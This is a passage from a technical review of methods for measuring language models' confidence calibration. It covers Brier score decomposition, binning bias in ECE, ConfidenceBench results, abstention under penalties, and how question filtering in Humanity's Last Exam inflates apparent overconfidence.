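squared loss = average of (r − a)² − average of (a − A)² + A(1 − A).

The three terms are calibration, resolution and outcome variance (called "uncertainty" in the earlier example). Outcome variance is the same for every method that scores the same answers.

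Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 hard questions right. It states 20% on 50 of them and gets 2 right, and it states 52% on the other 50 and gets 18 right. It is overconfident by 16 points in both groups. A constant reporter that gives the same answers but states 28% on all 100 is overconfident by 8 points.

| | Calibration | Resolution | Outcome variance | Squared loss | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
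| Two-level model | 0.0256 | 0.0256 | 0.16 | 0.160 | 0.16 |
| Constant reporter | 0.0064 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.166 | 0.08 |

The two-level model has twice the MAD of the constant reporter but a slightly lower squared loss. Its miscalibration adds 0.0256 to its squared loss, but it offsets all of that by separating the questions it nearly always fails from those it sometimes gets right. MAD measures only the miscalibration. Subtracting 16 points from each of the two-level model's reports would lower its squared loss to 0.134, while the best possible correction to the constant reporter, from 28% to 20%, would lower its loss only to 0.160.

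We can roughly reconstruct the same terms for GPT-3. The constant baseline has no resolution, and Lin and colleagues note that its MAD is just the difference in accuracy between the training and test questions. Subtracting the square of its MAD from its squared loss therefore gives the outcome variance, which is 0.153 − 0.085² = 0.146 on Multiply-divide and 0.341 − 0.311² = 0.244 on Multi-answer. These variances correspond to accuracies of about 18% and 58%. Both results imply that the baseline's constant was about 26%, and this agreement suggests that the reconstruction is sound.

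On Multiply-divide, the trained model's squared loss of 0.155 is 0.009 above the outcome variance. Its calibration term must be at least 0.19², or 0.036, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. Its resolution must then be at least 0.027, counting any benefit from differences in confidence within a bin. The baseline's calibration term is 0.007. So the trained model was much worse calibrated than the baseline but made up nearly all the difference through resolution, as in the small example.

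The baseline did well on Multiply-divide because those questions happened to be about as hard as the training questions. A constant of 26% is only 8 or 9 points off when accuracy is 18%, but 31 points off when accuracy is 58%. Lin and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, saying that the baseline should do reasonably well on squared loss there and very well on MAD. The trained model's MAD was similar on the two groups, at 16.4 and 19.0, so how it compared with the baseline depended mainly on which questions the researchers chose for the test.

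Siegert suggests a stricter comparison, in which a forecast is useful only if its squared loss is below the outcome variance. That variance is the loss you would get by knowing the accuracy on the test questions in advance and reporting it as the probability every time. The trained model meets this standard on Multi-answer (0.220 against 0.244) but not on Multiply-divide (0.155 against 0.146). The version with five labels fails on Multi-answer (0.290) but meets the standard on Multiply-divide (0.127).

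Misstating a single probability can be enough to fail the test. In Siegert's example, an event has a probability of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%, each equally often. The forecaster always states the exact probability, except when it is 55%, which they state as 100%. This error raises the calibration term to 0.034, above the resolution of 0.029.

### How bins distort calibration error

Wide bins can hide miscalibration. In an example from *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), a model states 25% or 75% at random, and half its answers are right whichever number it states. Every report is off by 25 points. But if all the answers go into one bin, the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 50%, so the measured calibration error is zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that, with unlimited data, binning never raises the measured error.

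Narrow bins have the opposite problem. When a bin holds few answers, its accuracy can differ from the true value by chance, and because the metric takes the absolute gap, differences in either direction add to the error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 200 answers, each with a stated confidence of 80% and a true 80% chance of being right. The expected calibration error is about 0.02 if all the answers go into one bin, but about 0.07 if the evaluator divides them into ten bins of 20.

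Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias in simulations where they knew the true calibration error. They modelled the confidences on those of an image classifier, made the simulated classifier perfectly calibrated, and drew 200 answers at a time. With 15 equal-width bins, ECE was systematically well above zero. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, so it can hide real improvements. They also compared three methods of correcting confidence on ten image classifiers. Standard ECE agreed with their best estimate of which method worked best for only three of the ten.

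Bins holding equal numbers of answers, as in MAD, gave less biased results than bins of equal width. When a model is confident, most of its answers fall in the top one or two equal-width bins, and the other bins are nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues recommend either subtracting an estimate of the bias or using a method they call a sweep, which increases the number of equal-count bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next. The sweep agreed with the best estimate for seven of the ten classifiers.

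Better binning can't make up for too few questions. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that reliably detecting a calibration error of 10% takes at least 500 samples, and detecting one of 2% takes 10,000. Many question sets, including TruthfulQA, are far too small to detect a 2% error reliably.

Squared loss needs no bins, so it doesn't have this bias. Its calibration and resolution terms do, because luck inflates both. In 100 simulated runs of 250 forecasts each, Siegert found that the standard estimates of both terms were too high by about 0.003, roughly a tenth of their true values. One term is added and the other subtracted, so the errors almost cancel in the total. An evaluator with a few hundred answers can therefore trust a difference in squared loss more than a claim about how much of it comes from calibration.

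### Smoothed calibration error

Binning can also put reports of 89% and 91% in different bins while 91% and 99% share one. Smoothed measures avoid this by estimating the accuracy at each confidence level from all the answers, giving more weight to those with similar confidence. The best known is Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE, which uses a fixed rule to set how quickly the weights fall off, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose.

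Smoothing a calibration error doesn't make it sensitive to resolution. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that plots based on smooth ECE made it hard to choose between two correction methods because they left out sharpness. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) split each response into separate claims and estimated a confidence for each. On trivia questions, this reduced GPT-4o's ECE to 0.006, from 0.090 with a simpler method, and its smooth ECE to 0.007, from 0.079. But the Brier score rose from 0.163 to 0.208 and AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.623, so the method probably improved calibration while reducing resolution.

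The same results show that smooth ECE is on a different scale from ordinary ECE when errors are large, so a smooth ECE of 0.4 can mean near-total failure. One method was almost always confidently wrong on GPT-4o's TruthfulQA answers. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.997, but its smooth ECE was 0.395.

### A few round numbers

Most of this theory assumes that confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, but language models use only a few values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, a study from Amazon, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé used the open model Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It gave only eight different confidence values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. On three other datasets it used 11 or 12 values.

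*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found the same habit in six models that could choose any whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those, which would make its log loss infinite without clipping. Some of the study's figures look doubtful, such as GPT-5.2's 78% accuracy on the school-level maths problems in GSM8K, so the exact values deserve caution.

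Clustering makes the choice of bins matter more. For the same GPT-5.2 answers, Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins and 0.051 with ten equal-count bins. Equal-count bins did better in the simulations, but if two-thirds of the answers have a confidence of 100%, they split identical reports across six or seven bins, and the noise in each bin adds to the measured error. A simple alternative is to group answers by stated value, as Siegert does in a simulation with six possible forecasts. This prevents errors at different confidence levels from cancelling, although accuracies will still be noisy for values the model rarely uses.

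Sparse confidences also limit which rejection thresholds users can choose. Suppose a user wants to reject the least confident classifications until the rest are 98% accurate. On the film reviews, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that rejecting 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's classifications gave 97.9% accuracy, and the next available threshold required rejecting 39.7%. Some evaluators draw straight lines between these points when they calculate the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which gives credit for thresholds that don't exist. When the researchers replaced the straight lines with steps, the method that had ranked first of five fell to last.

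The proposed remedy is to weight each possible digit of the confidence by its token probability, which increased the number of distinct confidence values from 8 to 630. The user could then reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the classifications. Across the four datasets, though, ECE fell only from 0.235 to 0.234. The extra values gave users more thresholds but did not correct the model's overconfidence. The remedy also requires token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide.

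### When the measurement changes the winner

The choice between stated confidence and token probabilities can depend more on the text before the answer than on the bins. In the experiment by Kim and Kang described earlier, changing that text changed the difference in ECE between the two signals by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the average difference of 0.304. Replacing ECE with a smoothed or other bin-free measure changed the difference by at most 0.027 on average.

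The prompt affects how high the token score is. After the bare question, the score averaged 0.149 and was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the full prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. Which prompt gives better calibration therefore depends on how hard the questions are. The full prompt did better in 8 of the 10 cases where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where accuracy was below 50%. Similarly, in CalibratedMath, GPT-3's token probabilities were far too low on the easier Multi-answer questions and much closer to accuracy on Multiply-divide.

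The prompt text also changes which answers get the higher scores. The AUROC of the token score rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the full prompt, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. Stated confidence therefore looks better than the token score at picking out wrong answers if the evaluator uses the bare question, but worse if they use the full prompt. Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess. Asking for a probability as well made almost no difference to AUROC.

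Correcting the token scores afterwards helps only if the text before them stays the same. Kim and Kang fitted a correction on scores measured after one of two texts and applied it to scores measured after the other. In all 20 combinations, the Brier score was worse than with a correction fitted on scores from the same text. The average difference was between 0.05 and 0.15, depending on the method and direction.

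Stated confidence can depend more on the form of an answer than on whether it is correct. When Kim and Kang supplied the answer to a trivia question and asked only for a probability, the models rated the standard form of a correct answer about 15 points higher than another accepted form, but rated a correct answer only about 6 points higher than a plausible wrong one.

Kim and Kang recommend publishing the full prompt, the rule for marking answers correct, the type of bins, and a ranking metric such as AUROC. They also checked what 12 earlier studies had disclosed. Lin and colleagues did not explain how they combined token probabilities for answers longer than one token, so other researchers can't exactly reproduce the token-probability row in the CalibratedMath table.

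## ConfidenceBench: one Brier score as the measure of calibration

ConfidenceBench, a benchmark from July 2026, uses the Brier score (squared loss) as the single number a leaderboard needs for each model. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) present it as a measure of calibration distinct from accuracy. But the score also depends heavily on how many answers are right, so it doesn't separate the two as cleanly as they suggest.

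The benchmark has 200 four-option multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories. Spatial questions ask where objects end up after a series of movements, and maths questions need several precise steps. Word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The "unknowable" questions require having seen a particular object or event. One asks for the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. The first author wrote all the questions without help from a language model, and the researchers keep them private so they don't end up in training data.

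The researchers prompted each model for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 means guessing at random among the four options. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were given every question three times. When a model refused or gave no readable answer, the researchers substituted a random answer with 25% confidence. They argue that leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better. Most refusals came on word-lookup questions, usually because the model declined to reproduce copyrighted text. One human volunteer also answered all 200 questions, with internet access and exactly one minute for each.

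In the table, a is the share of answers that were right. A model that gave the same answers but always stated a as its confidence would have a Brier score of a(1 − a). The skill score is the percentage by which the actual Brier score is lower than a(1 − a).

| | Brier score | Accuracy | a(1 − a) | Skill score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.182 | 44% | 0.069 |
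| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.143 | 28% | 0.086 |
| Human | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.208 | 50% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.179 | 35% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.183 | 34% | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.201 | 35% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.208 | 36% | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.188 | 25% | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.214 | 32% | 0.096 |
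| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.190 | 22% | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.207 | 11% | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.220 | 13% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.212 | 0% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.239 | 5% | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.244 | −3% | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.247 | −48% | 0.344 |

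All three companies have since released newer models, so the ranking describes an earlier generation.

### How much of the score is accuracy

ffrench-Constant and colleagues support their claim by pointing out that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. But it ties for the best Brier score to three decimal places, and across the 15 models the correlation between accuracy and Brier score is −0.90. More accurate models might also be better calibrated, so the correlation alone doesn't settle the matter. The constant reporter shows how much accuracy can do by itself. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had stated 83% on every question, it would have scored about 0.143 and still beaten eight of the 15 models, without giving any hint of which answers were wrong.

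The human scored almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro but gained more by varying their confidence. The human got 70.5% of answers right, so reporting 70.5% confidence every time would have scored 0.208. Varying their confidence improved on that by 0.103, while Gemini's equivalent gain was 0.040. In the Brier decomposition, this gain is resolution minus the calibration term. The calibration term can't be smaller than the square of the ECE, so the human's resolution must be at least 0.106. For Gemini to match that resolution, its calibration term would have to be 0.066, an RMS calibration error of about 26 points. Its ECE is below 9 points, so it almost certainly separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the human did.

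The human's accuracy is uncertain. The paper gives 88% for maths, 92% for spatial questions, 56% for word lookup and 28% for unknowable questions. With 50 questions in each category, these average 66%, not 70.5%. At 66%, the constant reporter would score 0.224 and the human's skill score would be 53%, so the comparison with Gemini would favour the human even more.

Much of this discrimination could come from recognising the category. A reporter who gave every question in a category the human's accuracy for that category would score 0.157, achieving more than half of the improvement from 0.224 to the human's 0.105. Knowing that nobody can work out the colour of a kiosk is useful, but much easier than knowing which of two calculations contains a slip.

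Skill scores also change how the models compare. Gemini 3.1 Pro drops from joint first to seventh of the 15. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models within a generation are better calibrated. GPT-5 High and Standard do have lower Brier scores than the smaller GPT-5 Mini and Nano, but all four have skill scores between 34% and 36%, so the differences in Brier score mostly reflect accuracy. Nano's skill score is somewhat less reliable because the model refused 18.7% of the time, and the researchers replace each refusal with 25%, which is well calibrated by construction.

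### The random-guessing baseline

Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. The paper uses this score as its baseline, and five of the 15 models do worse. The baseline is misleading for models that get most questions right. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will succeed, notes that the scale of the Brier score depends on the share of right answers. A calibrated constant reporter with accuracy a has an expected score of a(1 − a), which is 0.1875 at both 25% and 75% and higher in between, so it does worse than the random guesser if its accuracy is between those values. The constant reporter in the ten-answer example scored 0.24.

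Claude Opus 4.1, for example, has a Brier score of 0.191, which is worse than the random guesser's 0.1875 but better than the 0.220 it would get by always stating its own accuracy as its confidence. Only three models fail to beat their own constant reporter, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, misses by less than 0.001. The evidence of miscalibration is much stronger for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367. A calibrated reporter's expected Brier score is at most 0.25, which is also what any model would get by stating 50% on everything. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

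The unknowable questions also limit how good a score can be, if their answers really are unknowable. A model that answered the other 150 questions correctly with complete certainty and guessed on these 50 with 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.047 and an expected accuracy of 81%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was higher, so it must have got at least 31% of the unknowable questions right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that strong models stated 25% on these questions but were right far more often. The options presumably contained clues, and the prompt's explanation of 25 may have encouraged models to use that number. The paper describes this underconfidence as preferable to overconfidence in most uses, but the Brier score penalises both equally.

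### What to report beside the Brier score

Any Brier score should be reported alongside accuracy, because a model can state well-calibrated confidence in useless answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error. Its Brier score would also be a perfect zero. A model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has the worst possible score on both metrics.

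The signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident overall, which the Brier score doesn't show because it squares the errors. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* describes a simulation with 1,000 cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster adds 10 points to the true probabilities, and another adds or subtracts 10 points at random. Both have a median Brier score of 0.176, but the first has a gap of 9.5 points and the second a gap of zero. Opposite errors cancel in the gap, so an evaluator should also report it for each category. Flash-Lite, for example, was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions but slightly underconfident on unknowable ones.

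AUROC, which ConfidenceBench doesn't report, would measure discrimination directly. On a test that mixes maths with unknowable questions, AUROC within each category would be more informative than overall AUROC, for the reason given above. But AUROC and ECE are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show whether a gain in one is worth a loss in the other. Flores and colleagues note that decomposing the Brier score puts calibration and discrimination on a common scale.

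A skill score corrects for the accuracy baseline but has limits. The baseline is a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy on the test, which isn't available to a real model in advance. It also differs between models because their answers differ. A model with a skill score of zero can still report informative confidence, because resolution can offset miscalibration, as it did in CalibratedMath. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE of 0.198 implies a calibration term of at least 0.039, so correcting the miscalibration could lower its Brier score to about 0.17.

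Even ideal confidence can show little skill if all the questions are about equally hard. In another simulation from *On misconceptions*, 300 cases had true chances between 30% and 70%, and a forecaster who knew every chance exactly did worse than the constant reporter in about 3% of runs.

### How precise a score from 200 questions is

The ± figures in the ConfidenceBench results are standard deviations across the three runs (0.006 for Claude Opus 4.6, for example). They show how much a model's score varies when it answers the same questions again, not how much it would change with 200 new questions of the same kinds.

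A simple model can roughly estimate the second quantity. Suppose a calibrated reporter states 25% on the 50 unknowable questions and 92% on the other 150. Its expected Brier score is 0.102, close to the best in the table. For an answer with confidence r, the variance of the squared loss is (2r − 1)² × r(1 − r), which is about 0.052 at 92% and 0.047 at 25%. The standard error of the mean over 200 answers is therefore 0.016. The 95% range is about 0.07 to 0.13, which includes the scores in the first six rows of the table.

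Repeating the questions reduces the standard error very little. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from chance in the model's answers. Averaging over several runs reduces only the second part. With Opus 4.6's variation between runs, three runs would reduce the standard error from 0.016 to about 0.015. An evaluator who treated the 600 answers as independent would get 0.009, and Miller warns against this kind of pooling. Claude Opus 4.5 illustrates the problem with pooling, since its accuracy didn't change between runs.

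Comparisons between models can be more precise than the individual scores. If two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the standard error of the per-question differences in score, which removes the variation from questions that are hard for both models. Suppose each model has a standard error of 0.015 and their losses have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference is then 0.015, compared with 0.021 for two unrelated scores. On that assumption, Opus 4.6's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.042) would be hard to attribute to luck, but its lead over GPT-5 High (0.018) could be luck. Doing this calculation properly requires the results for each question, and the paper publishes only aggregates.

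The human's advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro in discrimination is probably not luck, because the two gains over the constant reporter differ by 0.063, with a standard error of roughly 0.02. There was only one volunteer, so we can't infer how other people would compare.

Scores for single categories are much less precise. A reporter that states 25% on 50 unknowable questions and is right a quarter of the time has a standard error of 0.03 around its expected score of 0.1875. The usual 95% range calculated from a standard error is also less reliable with so few questions, because it relies on the central limit theorem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred questions.

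### Whether good confidence leads to good decisions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues hope that reliable confidence will let AI systems abstain from answering or ask for human review when they are likely to be wrong. In January 2026, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested whether models act on their own confidence in this way. Ten models answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school-level maths). A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost a penalty stated in the prompt, which ranged up to 100 points. With a penalty of L, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least L/(1 + L). That threshold is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

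Stated confidence, ECE and Brier score barely changed as the penalty rose, as they should, because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models also kept answering almost every question. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

On GPQA Diamond with penalties of 10 or more, Gemini 3 Flash had a respectable Brier score of 0.097 and a respectable ECE of 0.066. But its average points, divided by 1 + L (where L is the penalty) so that different penalties are comparable, were −0.063, and it would have scored higher by never answering. When the researchers applied the right threshold to its stated confidence, the average rose to 0.007. GPT-5 nano's average confidence was 68%, far below the threshold, yet its decisions matched what its confidence implied on only 0.5% of questions. It averaged −0.274. With the threshold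 applied, it would have abstained and averaged zero.

An externally applied threshold works only as well as the confidence estimates it uses. On Humanity's Last Exam, it improved all ten models' scores at high penalties, but the models were so overconfident that every score stayed below zero. On GSM8K, it slightly lowered GPT-5 nano's score averaged over all penalties, from 0.434 to 0.425. The model got nearly everything right but its mean confidence was only 81%, so the threshold discarded good answers. Its Brier score of 0.055 looks excellent unless it is compared with a constant reporter's.

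In other experiments, models were more responsive when the prompt stated the threshold. Kalai and colleagues gave four frontier models factual questions with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and all four abstained more as the threshold rose. At the two higher thresholds, they still scored worse than a model that always abstains. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that GPT-4o's abstentions depended on both the stated threshold and its confidence, but that it was too cautious. When its confidence, measured from token probabilities, was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. They also changed the internal activations associated with confidence in the open model Gemma 3 27B, and abstention fell from 66.5% at the lowest setting to 7.0% at the highest, which shows that confidence can influence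 decisions even when the resulting policy is poor.

A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is following the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. To test whether a model can decide for itself when to answer, an evaluator therefore has to vary the penalty or threshold and score the model's decisions.

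If software makes the decision instead, the confidence has to remain accurate on the questions users ask. Moon also tried this, using each model's probability that its own answer was true, corrected to match the model's accuracy on a set of trivia questions. On a second set of factual questions, 29% of the answers met a 75% threshold after correction, and accepting them gave a worse result than abstaining on every question.

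## Humanity's Last Exam: calibration on questions kept because models failed them

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tested every question on several leading models and kept the ones they failed, whereas ConfidenceBench wrote its questions without consulting a language model. A filter like HLE's can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. The high calibration errors that models get on HLE, which people often cite as evidence of overconfidence, may therefore partly reflect the filter.

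HLE has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, including abstract mathematics, hummingbird anatomy and the syllables of Biblical Hebrew. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected them from nearly 1,000 experts, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a version of the paper appeared in Nature in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

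### How the filter worked

Contributors had to test each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before submitting it, and questions without images were also tested on o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question passed only if all the models got it wrong. A multiple-choice question passed if at most one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to expert review. The builders later used models with web search to find and remove questions whose answers were easy to look up.

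SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, was also filtered using model answers, but less strictly than HLE. Wei and colleagues showed each question writer four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and the writer had to think of a new question if none was wrong. If each answer has an independent 80% chance of being right, a question passes this filter 59% of the time. It would pass less than 0.2% of the time if all four answers had to be wrong, as in HLE. SimpleQA therefore keeps many questions that models usually get right, but it is still not a representative sample of factual questions.

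### The confidence prompt and the calibration error

HLE prompts models for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the key and extracts the score. If the response contains no score, o3-mini records 100%. This raises the calibration error of a model that often leaves the score out, because each wrong answer without one counts as a fully confident mistake.

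The published metric is the RMS calibration error, calculated with code that Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for a 2022 paper on image classifiers. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its settings as p = 2, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and β = 100, which is the target number of answers per bin. The code sorts the answers by confidence and splits them into bins of about 100, which makes 25 bins for the full set.

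Other descriptions of the metric differ. Zhai and colleagues call β a smoothing parameter, and *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives a formula with 20 equal-width bins. These differences matter little when errors are as large as HLE's. With 100 answers per bin, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an error of about 3 points at 10% accuracy and 5 points at 50%, while the published errors range from 20 to 89 points.

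### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The first eight rows are the original results from Phan and colleagues. The others come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, whose latest dated update is from September 2026. All figures are percentages. The last column is 100 minus the model's accuracy, which is approximately the calibration error it would have if it gave the same answers but always stated 100% confidence.

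| | In the filter? | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7 | 89 | 97 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0 | 87 | 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1 | 84 | 96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 | 88 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6 | 82 | 93 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0 | 83 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | No | 8.5 | 73 | 92 |
| o3-mini, high effort (text only) | No | 13.4 | 80 | 87 |
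| Kimi K2.5 | No | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark | No | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | No | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | No | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| Top leaderboard entry | No | 54.8 | 39 | 45 |

The best models also score above 50% in independent tests. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2%.

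Calibration errors have fallen a lot since 2025, but much of the fall comes from higher accuracy. Gemini's error fell from 88 to 51 between versions 1.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. If both versions had stated 100 on every question, the error would still have fallen from 95 to 54. Relative to that always-certain figure, Gemini did not improve, which fits Dai and Wang's finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on most questions. OpenAI's models did improve, from 91% of the always-certain figure for GPT-4o to 68% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

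For the oldest models, the calibration error almost entirely reflects how high their stated confidence was. GPT-4o was right on only 2.7% of the questions, so an error of 89 means that its average confidence was between about 75% and 92%. That is high for graduate-level questions, but the builders had used GPT-4o to help filter them, which guaranteed that it would get nearly all of them wrong.

### How a filter creates overconfidence

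Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions. It states 90% confidence on 500 of them and gets 450 right, and it states 50% on the other 500 and gets 250 right. A benchmark builder keeps only the 300 questions the model got wrong, 50 from the first group and 250 from the second. The model's mean confidence on these is (50 × 0.9 + 250 × 0.5)/300, or 0.567, and its accuracy is zero.

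If the builder instead filters with a second model that matches the first model's success rate on each group but makes its mistakes independently, the filter again keeps about 50 questions from the first group and 250 from the second. The first model answers 90% of the 50 and 50% of the 250 correctly, for a total of 170 out of 300. Its accuracy is 0.567, the same as its mean confidence, and it is still perfectly calibrated at both confidence levels.

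Real models fall between these extremes. Suppose that on half the questions in each group the two models always succeed or fail together, and on the other half their results are independent. The 300 surviving questions then include 150 that the first model is certain to get wrong. It gets 85 of the other 150 right, so its accuracy and calibration error are both 0.283.

| Questions kept | Number | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
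|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| Those the model itself got wrong | 300 | 0.567 | 0 | 0.567 |
| Those another model got wrong, errors independent | 300 | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0 |
| Those another model got wrong, half of outcomes shared | 300 | 0.567 | 0.283 | 0.283 |

All three filtered sets have the same mix of 90% and 50% questions, and all are harder than the original 1,000. The model looks overconfident only on the sets with shared errors. Harder questions don't make a model look overconfident if it recognises the difficulty and lowers its confidence accordingly.

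Difficulty that the model does not recognise has the same effect as shared errors. Suppose a model states 50% on 100 questions, of which 50 have a 90% chance of a right answer and 50 have a 10% chance. The model is calibrated on the full set. Now suppose the filter keeps only the questions that a second model fails, and that this model has the same chances on each question. The filter keeps about 5 of the easy questions and 45 of the hard ones. The first model still states 50% on these, but gets about 9 right, or 18%. The two models' errors are independent on any single question, but correlated across questions with the same stated confidence. A calibrated model stays calibrated after filtering only if, at each confidence level, its accuracy is the same on the kept questions as on the full set.

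Using several filter models strengthens the selection only through this kind of overlap. If a question were kept only when five independent models with the same success rates all failed it, nearly all the surviving questions would come from the 50% group, and a calibrated model would still get half of them right.

A model used to filter the questions can still score above zero on those that remain, because it doesn't always give the same answer twice. Phan and colleagues attribute the low but non-zero scores to this, and they chose not to filter the questions again to eliminate such scores. They also warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

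### Models released long after the filter

HLE's filter did not use models from 2026, so their errors on HLE can depend less on the filter. In the example above, the artificial gap is 0.567 times the fraction of questions with fully shared outcomes. If a newer model shared outcomes with the filter model on a tenth of the questions instead of half, the gap would fall from 28 points to 6.

The overlap may be larger than the difference in age suggests. Models from different companies learn from similar text and can pick up the same misconceptions. Some questions also look easier than they are, and every model may miss the same complication. Grok 2 wasn't used to filter the questions, yet its accuracy and calibration error were almost the same as GPT-4o's. We can't tell from HLE whether Grok 2 shared most of its errors with the filter models or was overconfident on hard questions in general.

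Selection alone would have to be very strong to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's result. Suppose the model were calibrated on unfiltered questions and its stated confidence on HLE averaged 95%. For its accuracy to fall to 46%, about half of HLE would have to be questions that it was bound to fail along with the 2024 models.

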